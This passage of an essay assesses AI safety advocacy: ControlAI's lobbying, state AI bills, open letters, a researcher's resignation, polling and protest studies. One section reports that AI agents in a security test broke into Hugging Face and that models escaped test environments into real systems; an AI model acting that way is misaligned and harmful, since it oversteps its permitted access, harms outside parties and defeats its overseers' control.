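lgonza concludes that ControlAI's briefings produced more endorsements per member of staff than campaigns that relied on the public, including Zero Hour. The figures do not clearly support this for Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a Climate and Nature Bill. If one person handled its parliamentary work, it gained about 45 supporters per staff member per year, well above ControlAI's 31. If two did, it gained about 22. Zero Hour also had some 15 mostly voluntary workers and 75,000 registered supporters, but leaving out their labour is consistent with leaving out the rest of ControlAI's staff, who numbered between six and 12. ControlAI was certainly faster, with about 94 signatures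 a year to Zero Hour's 45.

Several features of the comparison favour ControlAI. The co-authors have ties to the group, and they conclude that it should get more money. They chose the eight campaigns for variety, not by a fixed rule, so a different eight might have produced a different ranking. They also rate ControlAI's request as demanding, although it partly repeated a manifesto promise, and say that the group began with no structural advantages such as well-connected founders. That is partly fair, but ControlAI started two years after the release of ChatGPT and could quote warnings from the AI companies' own chief executives. Other features favour the other campaigns, because the Big Ask's MPs had only signed a motion and members of the Conservative Environment Network had only endorsed broad principles.

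A more serious problem is that winning lawmakers' signatures does not ensure that a bill becomes law. Zero Hour won the support of 192 MPs, but when its bill came up for debate in January 2025, the House voted by 120 to 7 to adjourn, and the bill did not become law. It was easier for those MPs to sign than to vote against the government on a Friday, when most would normally be in their constituencies.

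The Big Ask got a law. Eighteen months after the campaign's launch, the government announced a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech, which sets out its plans for the coming session. By then, the Conservative leader, David Cameron, was competing for environmentally minded voters and had backed a bill too, which gave Labour ministers a reason to act. ControlAI has not yet been able to give ministers a reason like that. The Big Ask eventually had the signatures of 64% of MPs. ControlAI's campaign had about 7% in May 2026, and after two years the government still opposed its bill.

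British governments control most of the parliamentary timetable, so ControlAI most needs to persuade ministers. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all the non-industry voices combined. As lgonza acknowledges, ministers are supposed to meet companies, and the records do not show what anyone said. Many of the meetings may have been about investment. Still, the companies had regular access to ministers while ControlAI was briefing backbenchers.

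### Experiments on lobbying

None of this shows that meetings change what legislators do, because neither ControlAI nor any group in the comparison randomly chose which politicians to approach. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures that randomly assigned which legislators lobbyists would approach. The lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for the policies in question.

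State legislatures have few members, so these experiments could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as ControlAI's 48.5% might seem to imply. Most likely, the 48.5% mainly measures how many sympathetic politicians will sign a statement when someone explains it to them and asks. A more hopeful explanation is that new information may matter more to the lawmakers ControlAI meets. State legislators often know roughly where they stand on an ordinary bill before a lobbyist arrives, whereas Andrea says that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence. If this explanation is right, the effect of briefings should shrink as AI becomes a familiar issue.

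The setting of a meeting may also matter. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in California in which a lobbyist approached some legislators at their offices and others in social settings. Those approached socially were more likely to support the lobbyist's policy publicly. This is discouraging for a volunteer with a half-hour appointment, and it suggests that clients pay professional lobbyists partly for their long acquaintance with legislators.

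Money also affects who gets a meeting. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members who would attend were campaign donors, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices this and described the attendees to the rest as constituents. Senior policymakers were available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors. The experiment measured access, not votes, but people who meet only a junior aide must rely on someone else to persuade the member.

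ControlAI's American results are consistent with this. In about nine months, its team, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees, met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices, so most offices sent an aide. Its total has since passed 100 briefings for members and staff. Sanders and Casar proposed their own ban on superintelligence in September, but there is no public evidence that the briefings led to it.

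ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings in the next country it enters. It hopes to work in every G7 country, including France, which has 577 deputies and 348 senators. It could invite a random half of these lawmakers to a briefing and send the other half the statement with a short covering email. If a tenth of the first half accepted and half of those signed, it would gain about 23 signatures. If 2% of the other half signed after reading the email, it would gain about nine. The difference would show how many signatures the meetings had added. ControlAI could then compare the two groups' later votes and speeches to see whether the meetings had also changed what lawmakers did.

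### Volunteers as lobbyists

Volunteers can hold meetings like these too. ControlAI's *How to Help* tells them to contact public officials, make the case for targeted regulation and share ControlAI's policy brief. It suggests using personal connections to reach officials who don't publish their contact details, and offers a call with ControlAI's staff to anyone who has contacted more than five officials. Torchbearer Community runs a training programme for people who have never done advocacy, though the group hasn't yet assessed the results.

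Volunteers have a big advantage over ControlAI's advisers because they can vote for or against the politician they are meeting. Most British MPs hold surgeries, regular sessions where constituents can raise a problem in person, so a volunteer can often get an appointment without knowing anyone. The calls that won votes in Michigan also came from constituents, whereas the lobbyists in the experiments by Camp and his colleagues had no detectable effect. The two sets of experiments differed in many ways, but together they suggest that legislators care at least as much about who is asking as about the quality of the argument. The advantage is smaller in the House of Lords, whose members never face an election.

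However, volunteers know less than experienced advisers, and some brief better than others. An adviser who has given 50 briefings has heard the common objections, while a nervous volunteer may exaggerate a claim that the MP's researcher can easily check. A sensible compromise is for a constituent to request the meeting and bring someone with more experience.

PauseAI uses its PauseCon gatherings to prepare volunteers to meet lawmakers. In August 2025, volunteers in its British branch published an open letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, thinks lobbying has achieved more than the group's protests. This is only one person's judgement, but it deserves some weight because PauseAI is best known for protesting. The group may still have reason to protest, since some of the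 volunteers who now visit politicians joined because of a protest.

### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Advocates who meet American lawmakers have had their clearest successes in the states. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it, finding supporters and testifying for it. Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and regular outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

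Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Wiener accepted amendments that weakened it, and Anthropic then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The sponsors had persuaded most of the state's 120 legislators, but the governor could still block the bill, and the companies could lobby him too.

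Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, did the same. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no new liability for catastrophes. Encode sponsored this bill too, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

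New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, with Encode among its supporters. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final version drops that bar and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

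Encode sponsored both SB 53 and its predecessor, which is a more direct role than most groups have in the laws they claim credit for. OpenAI seems to have taken Encode seriously. In 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the group, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the company had demanded private messages about SB 53. But Encode had also filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring, so the subpoena doesn't prove that OpenAI was worried about its lobbying. SB 53 might also have had little force if Congress had passed the moratorium on state AI laws that summer. Wiener had his own reasons to try again after the veto, so California would probably have passed some transparency law without Encode, but perhaps later or with weaker protection for whistleblowers.

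In both states, the legislature had approved stronger rules than the governor would accept, and the most demanding clauses were removed late in the process. Emails and volunteer visits are usually aimed at the legislature's votes. A group that wants to protect a particular clause also needs people who understand the text and will still be available six months later, when the governor's staff propose different wording.

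### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small nonprofit in Washington, began lobbying Congress on catastrophic AI risk in 2023. Its staff met congressional aides and drafted a model law that would have required a licence for the most dangerous AI systems. ControlAI's claim that nobody had "genuinely tried" its plan is a little unfair, because the centre had been designing policies and taking them to legislators for more than a year before ControlAI first wrote to an MP.

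The centre closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Congress had not enacted its proposals, but that was weak evidence of how good its lobbying was, because almost no AI safety legislation was moving at the time. A funder could still reasonably have concluded that the lobbying wasn't working. Funders could have looked instead at earlier steps, such as whether aides came back with questions or asked for help with a draft. Barely a year after the closure, when the centre could no longer advise them, members of both parties were writing bills to let the government block dangerous AI models.

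## Reaching large audiences, and sudden rises in attention

A campaigner who briefs legislators full-time might hold a hundred meetings in a year. A popular video reaches more people than that in a minute, but hardly any of them can vote on a bill, and most will never contact anyone who can. Whether the video helps depends on how it affects viewers. It may change their opinion, convincing them that AI is more dangerous than they thought. It may raise salience, so that a danger they already believed in starts to affect how they vote. Or it may recruit them, so that an organisation can ask them to act later.

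A message can convince people that AI is dangerous without making it a political priority for them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters at the start of June. Of those voters, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly 25% said extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which means about 2% did both. If newly persuaded people behaved like those who already believed it, convincing another tenth of the electorate that extinction was likely would add less than one percentage point to the share who give AI priority.

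### An experiment on news coverage

The best evidence on how news coverage affects public discussion comes from *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017). The researchers recruited 48 American media outlets, most of them small, that were willing to let them randomise when stories ran. For each trial, a few outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected other news to be similar, and randomly chose one of them for the articles to run. They compared how much people on Twitter discussed that policy area in each week.

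In the weeks when the articles ran, people wrote about 13,166 more posts on the policy area. That is roughly 63% of a normal day's total, or an increase of about 9% over the week. Opinion in the posts also moved slightly towards the position the articles took.

This is a large effect for a handful of small outlets, and the random timing makes it credible. It suggests that AI safety groups could gain from persuading several publications to run related stories in the same week. But the researchers counted posts, which show that people were discussing a subject, not that it would affect their votes. AI is also in the news every day now, so a few extra articles would probably increase discussion less than they did for a subject with less coverage.

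### Open letters

Advocates have often tried to create news by publishing letters signed by famous people. In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major lab paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

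Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy because the sentence didn't commit them to any action. It has still been useful to campaigners, who can tell a sceptical politician that the companies' leaders agree with them about the risk. ControlAI's statement for British parliamentarians relies on it.

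The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, made a much more specific demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 people eventually signed. In a survey that month, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The letter's organisers therefore did not need to change many people's minds about the policy. The list of signatories was more useful for showing politicians that they could support a ban without leaving their own side, because it included both Bannon and Barack Obama's national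 security adviser, Susan Rice.

It is hard to say how much the letters changed opinion. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Both 2023 letters came out during that rise, but in the same period GPT-4 was released and tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time.

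### A bestseller and many videos

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. Its readers spent hours with the argument, while participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read headlines for a minute or two. A book also gives journalists a reason to interview its authors. It has been less successful at recruiting people. Eight months after publication, the march pledge on its website had 1,056 signatures, although many readers may never have seen the page.

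Videos reach more people, but each person spends less time on them. *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compared channels by minutes watched per dollar spent, weighting the minutes by who was watching, how faithfully the video conveyed the ideas and how important its message was. The results varied a lot between channels.

The ranking of channels depends heavily on how a funder weights their audiences. For example, a hypothetical $100,000 video with two million views, averaging ten minutes each, costs half a cent per minute watched. A $5,000 interview with 40,000 views, averaging five minutes each, costs two and a half cents per minute, so the video looks five times better. But if the interview's audience consists of congressional aides, and the funder counts a minute of their time as worth ten minutes of anyone else's, the interview becomes twice as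 good as the video. The weights are matters of judgement, so two reasonable funders could rank the same channels in opposite orders.

The cost per minute also leaves out what viewers would have done otherwise. Someone who watches one AI safety channel instead of another adds to the first channel's total without learning anything new. Counting minutes also gives a viewer's tenth hour the same weight as the first, although a loyal fan has probably learned most of what she will by then. An average over past videos can mislead a donor paying for the next one, because a single hit may account for most of the views. A channel that gave viewers a trackable link to a contact tool could at least count how many wrote to a legislator, which is closer to what most funders want.

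### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Seven social media posts reached the largest audience of any warning about AI. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

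Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike received in 2024 when he resigned as one of OpenAI's heads of safety research.

These numbers overstate how many people took in the warning. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it. The opening post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, but the later one about AI killing everyone had only 24.1 million, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). About one in 200 of those views led to a like.

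Coxon's former colleagues then backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His reply got 40.2 million views, more than the post it quoted. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Another employee, Drake Thomas, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Within 72 hours, Zeteo had listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had warned of the danger.

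This looks like the kind of cascade Timur Kuran described, in which one person's honesty makes it safer for others to speak. It may be a less dramatic example than it seems, because some safety researchers had talked about extinction in public for years, and the change that week was partly that millions of people were listening. Still, an employee takes more of a risk by agreeing in public that her company might kill everyone than by saying so in private.

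Politicians and executives also responded quickly. The next day, Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which he did two weeks later. He may well have been drafting it already. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. paddo was unimpressed because Amodei still planned to keep building.

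PauseAI's British branch said that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. On 15 September it protested outside Downing Street, and the same day Louise Haigh, the Prime Minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. Joseph Miller, who runs the branch, told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that after three years of steady growth, everything had "completely changed" in a week.

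The sign-ups are the clearest effect of the episode on any advocacy group, but the figure comes from the group itself, and signing up may only mean joining a mailing list. If 20,000 people signed up and one in a hundred became an active volunteer, PauseAI UK would have gained 200 active volunteers, a big increase for a group whose first protest, in 2023, had two participants.

### Polls before and after

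Polls show little sign that the resignation changed what Americans think about AI. The best comparison is between two polls in which the same pollster asked the same question. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, after the resignation and a summer of alarming news, the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a question about daily life could miss a new fear of extinction.

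Questions about extinction itself are harder to compare because the wording differs. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). A Politico poll from 13 to 15 September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this, including 17% who thought it almost certain (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The ten-point difference could be partly or entirely because "moderate risk" is easier to agree to than "somewhat likely".

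In polls, the share of Americans saying AI was developing too fast fell instead. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll released on 8 October. The fall may not be real either, because the pollsters were different, but there is no sign of a surge.

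Support for a pause also depends heavily on the options people are given. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause because AI was already good enough, and 31% wanted to continue for its benefits. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% chose stopping until experts could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% chose slowing down. So even in the month after Coxon's warning, a group that wanted a total halt had less support than one that wanted a slowdown.

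Wiblin and others most want to raise salience, and the best data on it come from Gallup, which asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named advances in computers and technology in both August and September 2026. The September survey began a week before Coxon resigned, so many people answered before they could have heard of him. The question is also a demanding measure of salience, because people have to think of AI themselves, though they can name more than one problem. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named inflation or the high cost of living.

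Some evidence suggests that concern about AI is rising in Britain. YouGov found that 75% of Britons were already concerned in December 2025 that AI could threaten humanity. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry about AI's effects. This may not have changed people's habits, since YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons were still using AI every week.

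Nobody seems to have published how many people contacted legislators about AI that September. That number would be a better measure than any of these polls because it would show how many people cared enough to act. ControlAI and other groups that offer tools for contacting legislators could release weekly totals.

It is also unclear how long the interest lasted. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public tends to discover a problem with alarm, demand a solution, realise how much it would cost and then lose interest. By 12 October, SmarterArticles was asking why a country that feared extinction had gone back to using chatbots to draft its emails. Interest lasted longer among politicians. The British government was still announcing new AI plans in late November, and members of Congress were revising their bills in December. Downs thought that laws and agencies created while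 the public is enthusiastic often outlast that enthusiasm, so a short surge of interest can have a lasting effect if legislators pass a law in time.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in prepared the ground

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

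Political scientists call an event like this a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that policymakers and the public learn about at the same time. Such events can make people receptive to arguments they had ignored. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thinks the break-in helped Coxon's posts spread because it gave people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. She thinks worries about jobs and data centres, Coxon's confident tone and a senior colleague's quick agreement with him also helped.

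Comparing Coxon with Leike supports her explanation. Leike was much more senior, had led a well-known safety team and also accused his employer of neglecting safety, yet he reached a small fraction of her audience. The main change in the two years between them was that AI became far more capable and started to cause incidents that anyone could understand. But Coxon also said something more frightening than Leike, and X may have changed how it promotes posts.

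The break-in was not enough by itself. Miller describes steady growth at PauseAI UK until the week of the resignation, weeks after the break-in became public. In Gallup's monthly question, the share of respondents naming computers and technology went from under half a percent in July to 1% in August, a difference too small to mean much. Probably the break-in made the danger believable, and then an insider with something to lose told people what it might lead to. This suggests that the timing of a public warning matters a great deal, though campaigners can't control when such incidents happen.

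### Groups that were ready

Forlini also criticised Coxon for leaving people anxious without telling them what to do. He suggested no legislation, named no project that should be shut down and gave no examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. A friend of hers who covers local arts and culture read his posts and asked what to do about the apocalypse.

Groups that had prepared beforehand were in a good position to use the attention. Alex Sobel had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence hours before Coxon posted, and three days later ControlAI published the parliamentarians' letter supporting it. ControlAI had presumably been collecting signatures for some time, but Coxon's warning meant that ministers received the letter in a week when AI was leading the news. PauseAI UK was able to hold a protest within a week because it had local organisers who knew how to do it.

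California's privacy law is an older example of how much preparation can matter. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already gathering signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot when news broke in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. By June he had enough signatures. To persuade him to withdraw the measure, the legislature passed its own privacy law in about a week. Without a measure on the way to the ballot, legislators could have waited for people to forget the scandal.

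Groups that prepare before a shock can reach more people before interest fades. Suppose the number of people who want to do something about AI halves every five days after a shock. A group that takes 20 days to build a contact tool can then reach only a sixteenth of the people it could have reached with a tool working on day one. The rate is a guess, but any fast decline has a similar result. This is a reason for funders to support groups during quiet months, when they seem to be achieving little.

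A contact tool and a local chapter are useful for different people. If all of those 20,000 hypothetical sign-ups had used a contact tool to send one email, each of Britain's 650 MPs would have received about 31, more than the 22 calls that moved legislators in Michigan. MPs get far more mail than Michigan legislators did, so the effect would probably be smaller. A chapter can invite the same people to a meeting. Fewer will accept, but the chapter can keep in touch with attendees long after AI has stopped being front-page news.

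### Extinction or present harms

Coxon's success has reopened an argument about what campaigners should say. Many advocates think campaigners should talk about jobs, children and electricity bills, because few people can picture their own extinction. Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial in March 2026 that supports this view. The group had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

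The result agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues' earlier message test, and with how people rank their fears. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. When Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), asked people about the bad effects of AI, the most common answer was difficulty telling whether news is fake, at 81%.

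But the average effect of a message on ordinary people can be a poor guide to how well it recruits. If a campaign reaches a hundred million viewers and one in 5,000 joins, the movement gains 20,000 people. If Social Change Lab had put 500 people in each group, its trial would usually not have detected an effect that rare. A message about extinction could therefore be the best way to find the few people who will give up their weekends, even if it is the worst way to persuade a typical voter to sign a petition. The trial also took place before the break-in at Hugging Face, when loss of control was harder to imagine.

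Advocates who lead with extinction also argue that a different problem may have a different solution. A town that objects to a data centre's water use may be satisfied if the company recycles the water or builds somewhere else, but neither makes superintelligence less likely. A supporter who joined because of extinction will see at once why a ban on superintelligence matters, and won't feel misled later to learn that a ban is the group's main demand. But a group that insists on talking about extinction may never get to speak to the town.

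The best message also depends on who is giving it. Coxon could talk about extinction because he had spent three years building the technology and had just left. A stranger handing out leaflets lacks that authority and will probably do better to start with something the listener has seen for herself. Both could usefully talk about AI agents that break into other companies' computers, because this harm has already happened and is also an early form of losing control. Advocates may not have to choose sharply between loss of control and more familiar harms. In Ortutay and Sanders's figures, about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers.

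### Whether warnings advertise AI

Some critics object that this attention helps the AI companies. A chief executive who warns that his product could end the world is also claiming that it is the most powerful product ever made. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were marketing, while about half thought the warnings were sincere.

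Marketing is an unconvincing explanation for Coxon's behaviour. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), and he accused his former employer of gambling with people's lives. By the logic of Lohmann's signalling model, giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. An executive who issues a warning but keeps his job and shares gives much weaker evidence of sincerity.

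The critics have a better argument about sincere warnings, which is that people who hear that AI will be immensely powerful may decide to build it first. For example, Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had got many people interested in building it, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

At that time, few investors took human-level AI seriously. By March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, much of it on AI, so investors are unlikely to learn anything new from one more warning. The warnings haven't made the companies popular either. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Three in five Britons said they disliked the big AI firms, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really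 don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

A more serious worry is how governments will respond to warnings that dwell on AI's power. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and such warnings could strengthen his view. A defence minister who hears only that AI will soon be able to "hack anything", as Coxon put it, may want it sooner. Campaigners would do better to tell the minister how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not chosen as a target.

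## Peaceful marches and rallies

Peaceful protests, like the one PauseAI UK held a week after Coxon's resignation, give alarmed people something to do. Organisers also hope the protests will change decisions in several ways, each of which needs a different plan.

A large crowd shows politicians how many people care enough to give up a Saturday, as in Lohmann's signalling model. It also gives journalists pictures and a reason to cover the issue that day. In February 2026, only about 300 people marched past OpenAI's London office, but The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review both covered the march. Marches can also recruit, because people who share a worry meet there and may start a local group. They may also affect elections by persuading neighbours or by getting supporters to vote when they otherwise wouldn't have.

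Organisers who mainly want to show how many supporters they have should bring everyone to the capital on one day. If they mainly want recruits, they should hold many rallies close to where people live, with volunteers collecting phone numbers in the crowd. The best evidence comes from American protests, and it gives some support to the local approach but has serious gaps.

### Using rain as a natural experiment

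Protests tend to be biggest where the cause is already popular. If a town with a large rally later votes the protesters' way, it might have done so without the rally. Researchers can't randomly assign protests to towns, but rain keeps some people at home for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a protest that took place in many towns on a date fixed well in advance. (If organisers could wait for a good forecast, the weather would no longer be an accident.)
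2. Use past records to work out how likely rain was in each county on that date. (Seattle is wetter than Phoenix and also votes differently, so the fair comparison is between places with the same chance of rain.)
3. Check that rain reduced attendance.
4. Compare later votes in the counties where it rained with votes in the counties that stayed dry.
5. Divide the difference in votes by the difference in attendance, to get an effect per protester.

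The last step assumes that rain on the day changed later votes only by changing how many people protested.

Placebo tests check whether the method finds effects that can't be real. Researchers repeat the fourth step using rain on dates when nobody was protesting. If rain on an ordinary April day in 1993 seems to "predict" the election just as well, the original result probably came from chance or from some other difference between wet and dry counties. These tests also help because one storm soaks dozens of neighbouring counties, so 3,000 counties provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent cases would. Researchers can also check whether the rain "predicts" an earlier election, since rain in 2009 cannot have changed votes in 2008.

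### The Tea Party rallies

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the US tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. The researchers classed a county as rainy if at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell there that day.

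The results imply that, in a county of 100,000 residents, rain kept about 83 protesters at home and reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections by about 1,040, or 12.6 votes per missing protester. Rain did not increase the Democratic vote, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more conservatives to vote. The rallies also affected Congress. Representatives voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and Democrats were more likely to retire if it had not rained on the rally in their district.

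The placebo tests support these findings. None of the placebo dates between 1980 and 2008 produced a cumulative effect as large as that of rain on the day of the rallies, and rain that day did not predict the 2008 vote.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. If each of 440,000 protesters added 12.6 votes, the rallies produced about 5.5 million votes, or one in eight of those Republicans won in the 2010 House elections. A single afternoon could hardly do that by itself, but Madestam and colleagues argue that the rallies' effect grew over time. Places where the rallies stayed dry later had more local activists, more donations to a Tea Party fund and bigger rallies the next year. Many local groups began when organisers first met at a protest.

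This is hard to explain with the signalling model. A senator who knows that it rained in Cleveland should not take a small crowd there as a sign that voters are content. Even if he did at first, later polls and elections should have corrected him, and the effect on how members voted should have faded, but the researchers found no sign that it did. They conclude that signalling cannot fully explain the results and that personal contact between people at the rallies was crucial. For an AI safety group, this suggests that what volunteers do in the month after a march may matter as much as the size of the crowd.

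### The Women's March and Earth Day

About three million people joined the Women's March in January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. In *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) used unusual weather to estimate the march's effect on the 2018 House elections. Rain did not predict attendance, so they had an algorithm choose other weather measures that did. They estimated that an extra 1% of a county's population marching increased turnout and raised the vote share of women and candidates from under-represented groups by almost 13 percentage points. The algorithm makes this result harder to check, because some weather measures will match attendance by chance.

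Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women’s March on Female Political Representation*, which used distance from a march instead of weather, found less of an effect. More women ran in Republican primaries in places close to a march, but they did not win. Democratic women ran and won whether or not there had been a march nearby. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right, but Moresi's makes it less likely that local marches decided who got into Congress.

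The longest follow-up concerns the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. According to Notre Dame Magazine, an estimated 20 million Americans took part in marches, lessons, river clean-ups and other activities. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, found that places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, more carbon monoxide in the air and a higher risk of birth defects. Rain on other days did not predict birth defects, which suggests that the link was specific to Earth Day and not a result of rainy weather in general.

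The researchers tested five pollutants and found a clear effect only for carbon monoxide, and that result could easily be due to chance. The effect on attitudes was clear only among people who had been under 20 in 1970. Many of them probably spent the day in a classroom, so the study may be better evidence about school events than about marches.

### Dickens's review and the Black Lives Matter result

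In 2025, the independent researcher Michael Dickens reviewed the natural experiments on protest and concluded there was a 90% chance that protests work in at least some contexts. His best-known figure is that when 1% of the population protests, the side they favour gains about 12 percentage points of the vote.

In a county with 100,000 residents and 40,000 voters, 1% of the population is 1,000 protesters and 12 points of the vote is 4,800 votes, so each protester would be worth about five votes. At most about a quarter of 1% of Americans joined the Tea Party rallies, so the 12-point figure for a full 1% is already an extrapolation from much smaller protests. It does not imply that a march by 5% of the population would shift the vote by 60 points.

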